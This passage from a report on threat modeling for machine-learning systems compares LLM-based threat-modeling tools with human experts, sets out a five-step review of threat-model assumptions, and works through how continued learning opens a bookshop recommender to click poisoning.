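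Expert answers can themselves be incomplete. Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*, avoided this problem by using two practice applications with known, deliberate flaws. They compared their own tool, ThreMoLIA, which ran on GPT-5, with Microsoft's Threat Modeling Tool. An expert judged whether each flaw matched at least one of the threats listed:

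| Tool and input | AzureGoat (7 known flaws) | VulnBank (63 known flaws) |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's tool | 4 | 35 |
| ThreMoLIA, no extra documents | 7 | 46 |
| ThreMoLIA, some extra documents | – | 54 |
| ThreMoLIA, more extra documents | – | 52 |
| ThreMoLIA, both results with extra documents combined | – | 58 |

Adamov and colleagues report that ThreMoLIA scored 65 out of 70 overall and Microsoft's tool scored 39. ThreMoLIA's score relies on extra documents and combined results. Without them it scored 53, which is a fairer figure to compare with Microsoft's and still clearly higher. The best versions of ThreMoLIA found all ten flaws in VulnBank's AI customer support, and Microsoft's tool found none of them.

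Wrong threats did not lower the score, so a tool could improve its result by listing more threats. Combining results also helped less than it might have, because the misses overlapped. The two versions with extra documents missed 9 and 11 of VulnBank's flaws, including five that both missed. If their misses were unrelated, they would have shared about two. Repeating an analysis with the same model can therefore leave some of the same gaps.

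Other comparisons with human analysts were less favourable. *A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools* (Mollaeefar, Raciti and colleagues, 2025) used six tools to generate 56 threat models for two applications with biometric login, and compared them with four sets of answers from novices and experts. The tools performed poorly overall, especially on expert-level threats. *Extracting Threats from System Descriptions with LLMs* tested three models on 24 system descriptions with 745 known threats. The models found plausible threats, including some missing from the reference answers, but their output lacked an expert's depth and reliability.

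Even sorting threats into categories can produce errors. In *LLMs' Suitability for Network Security* (2025), language models sorted threats to 5G phone networks into STRIDE categories with at best 72 per cent accuracy.

A correct match may also be of little use to a developer. In *On the usefulness of LLM-generated threat descriptions*, Verreydt, Van Landuyt and colleagues cite an example where the tool STRIDE-GPT listed "log all successful and failed authentication attempts" as a threat, although it is a countermeasure. They argue that a useful description identifies the design flaw, proposes a remedy, explains why the threat matters and fits the particular system.

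Using another language model to judge the output saves work but can hide mistakes that both models make. *ThreatForest* (2026), which presents a tool for generating attack trees, acknowledges this problem and compares its panel of AI judges with a judge from a different model family. The two agreed to within one grade on 97.6 per cent of judgements. The results still go to human experts, since agreement between models does not prove that either is right.

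Several of these tests used models from 2024 and 2025, so newer models may do better.

### Whether the tools record assumptions

A language model has to guess whatever the system description leaves out, such as whether a connection is encrypted. If it guesses wrong, it may omit a real threat, and the user will not know why.

The tests of AegisShield and ThreMoLIA do not show whether the tools record such guesses reliably. Grofsky measured how readable AegisShield's threats were, how closely they matched the experts' and whether the tool could link them to a public catalogue of attack techniques. Adamov and colleagues measured how many flaws ThreMoLIA found. Neither test scored the tools on stating assumptions or correctly ruling out routes.

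In Beyer's method, anything in the system model that does not come from a source document must be labelled as an inferred assumption. If nobody can trace a claim to its source, the team deletes it, rewrites it as an assumption or records it as an open question. A senior reviewer approves the system model before anyone uses it to look for threats. Beyer has not tested the method in a controlled study and acknowledges that reviewers may still trust the AI's output too readily.

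### A review in five steps

A reviewer can check a threat model the same way whether a person or a tool wrote it. The reviewer starts with the diagram, because a route through a component missing from the diagram will not appear on any later list.

1. Compare the diagram with the running system. List the network connections, scheduled jobs, accounts and installed libraries, and find each one on the diagram. The sign of failure is something that exists but is not on the diagram, such as a nightly job that copies user data into the training set.
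2. Trace every excluded route to a written assumption. The sign of failure is a threat on the STRIDE chart that appears neither among the threats nor among the exclusions.
3. Ask what evidence supports each assumption. The sign of failure is evidence of what should happen instead of what does. For example, a policy may say that contractors lose access when they leave, but only the list of active accounts shows whether they do.
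4. Test the assumptions that exclude the most routes, starting with those where a mistake would do the most harm. To test "outsiders cannot add training data", submit a harmless record that contains an invented word and search the next few training sets for it. The sign of failure is that the word appears. If nobody can think of a test, the assumption is probably too vague.
5. Look for routes that the team excluded only by calling them out of scope. The sign of failure is a component that nobody else has agreed to study.

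For the first step, the reviewer should use written descriptions as well as the diagram. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues cite research by Mbaka and colleagues in which descriptions of the system and its threats were sometimes more useful than diagrams for judging whether an analysis was complete.

Their own study shows why the fifth step matters. They analysed only four of the company's ten processes because these were most likely to reveal threats specific to generative AI. This was reasonable for comparing methods, but the company could not treat the result as a threat model of the whole system.

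The five steps are better at finding unsupported exclusions than at finding threats nobody considered. To find more of those threats, a second team could analyse the system without seeing the first team's list. If each team missed 64 per cent of the threats and their misses were unrelated, their combined list would still omit 41 per cent. The real figure would probably be higher, because people tend to overlook the same difficult threats.

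### Changes that reopen the analysis

A review can become out of date as soon as the system changes. Tuma and Mbaka note that assumptions can become invalid as a project develops, and Beyer recommends revisiting them when teams, suppliers or connected services change. For a learning system, at least five changes should reopen the analysis:

| Change | Assumption it may make false | Routes to reconsider |
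|---|---|---|
| The team switches on continued learning | Users cannot influence training | Poisoning by anyone whose behaviour the system records |
| The system gets a new data source | The team knows who supplies its data | Poisoning or false inputs through the new source |
| An agent gets a new tool or permission | A malicious instruction could do little harm | Data theft and actions in the user's name |
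| Someone releases the model's weights | Attackers must send queries to study the model | Evasion attacks that an attacker can develop privately, without a query limit |
| Researchers publish a new attack | The attack is too difficult or expensive | Every route the team ruled out for that reason |

Releasing a model's weights gives the attacker more access. Letting the model keep learning from its users can reduce the access a route requires, because an attacker who once had to write to the training files may now need only an ordinary account. When the team reapplies the exclusion rule, it therefore has to recheck what each route requires as well as what the attacker has.

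A newly published attack can open a route without any change to the system, so someone has to follow the research. The other four changes usually start with a decision by someone inside the organisation, who may not know that an exclusion depends on what they are changing. The team can therefore require the assumption's owner to approve any change to the relevant setting before it is made. If the record links each assumption to the routes it excludes, the owner can check those routes first and then look for new ones.

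### A recommender that starts to learn

A hypothetical online bookshop shows five recommendations on each book's page. It picks the five other books that were clicked on by the most customers who also clicked on that book. At first, the shop calculates these lists once, from last year's clicks, and doesn't update them. A small publisher wants its thriller to appear on a bestseller's page.

The team rules out fake clicks because new clicks cannot change the lists. This is sound as long as nobody faked clicks last year, so the team also checks the old data for groups of accounts that behave alike.

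The shop then switches on continued learning and recalculates the lists every night from the last 30 days of clicks. The reason for ruling out fake clicks is now false. Suppose the fifth book on the bestseller's list shares 40 customers with the bestseller, and the thriller shares none. To get the thriller onto the list, the publisher needs 41 accounts that each click on both the thriller and the bestseller within the 30 days. If the shop has 200,000 active accounts, that is about 0.02 per cent of them.

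The thriller might then keep its place without further help. If 4,000 customers visit the bestseller's page each month and 1 per cent click on the thriller, it gains 40 real shared customers a month. The book it replaced no longer gets clicks from that page.

The team counts only customers who have bought a book, and assumes that nobody controls more than 20 such accounts. This stops the thriller, but not a book that already shares 25 customers with the bestseller and needs only 16 more. So the team also has someone check any book that rises suddenly.

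Later, the shop also starts using click data from visitors who have not logged in. It tells these visitors apart by a cookie, a small file stored in the browser. The publisher can delete the cookie and return as a new visitor. At one minute per visit, 41 visits take 41 minutes.

The assumption that nobody controls more than 20 customer accounts may still be true, but it no longer rules out the attack, because the publisher does not need any accounts. If the team checked only whether the assumption was still true, it would miss the new route.
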